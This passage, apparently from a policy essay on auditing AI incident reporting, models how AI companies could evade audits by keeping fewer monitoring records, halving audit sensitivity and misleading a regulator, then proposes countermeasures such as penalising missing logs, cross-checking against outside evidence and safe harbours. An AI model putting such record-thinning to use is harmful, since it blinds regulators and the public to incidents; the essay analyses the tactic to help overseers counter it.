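AI companies could respond to audits in the same way, by keeping fewer records for an auditor to find. Suppose deployers cut back their monitoring and the audit's sensitivity falls from 0.70 to 0.35. The same number of incidents would then produce about 14 positive audits instead of 23. A regulator that still used 0.70 in the formula would estimate that 4% of blank lines hid an incident, and might conclude that its audits had halved the number of hidden incidents.

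The regulator can make this less attractive by penalising missing logs instead of recorded incidents. It can also check companies' records against evidence the companies don't control, such as insurance claims, as the nursing-home study did with falls serious enough to need hospital care. Wei and Heim warn that a reporting system can rarely be used both to punish and to learn, since the prospect of a fine deters people from coming forward. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours for early, candid reports, and a random audit could offer something similar. If the regulator promised not to fine companies for incidents found in its random sample, the promise would cover only about 25 of the 810 hidden positives, and the regulator could still pursue the rest.
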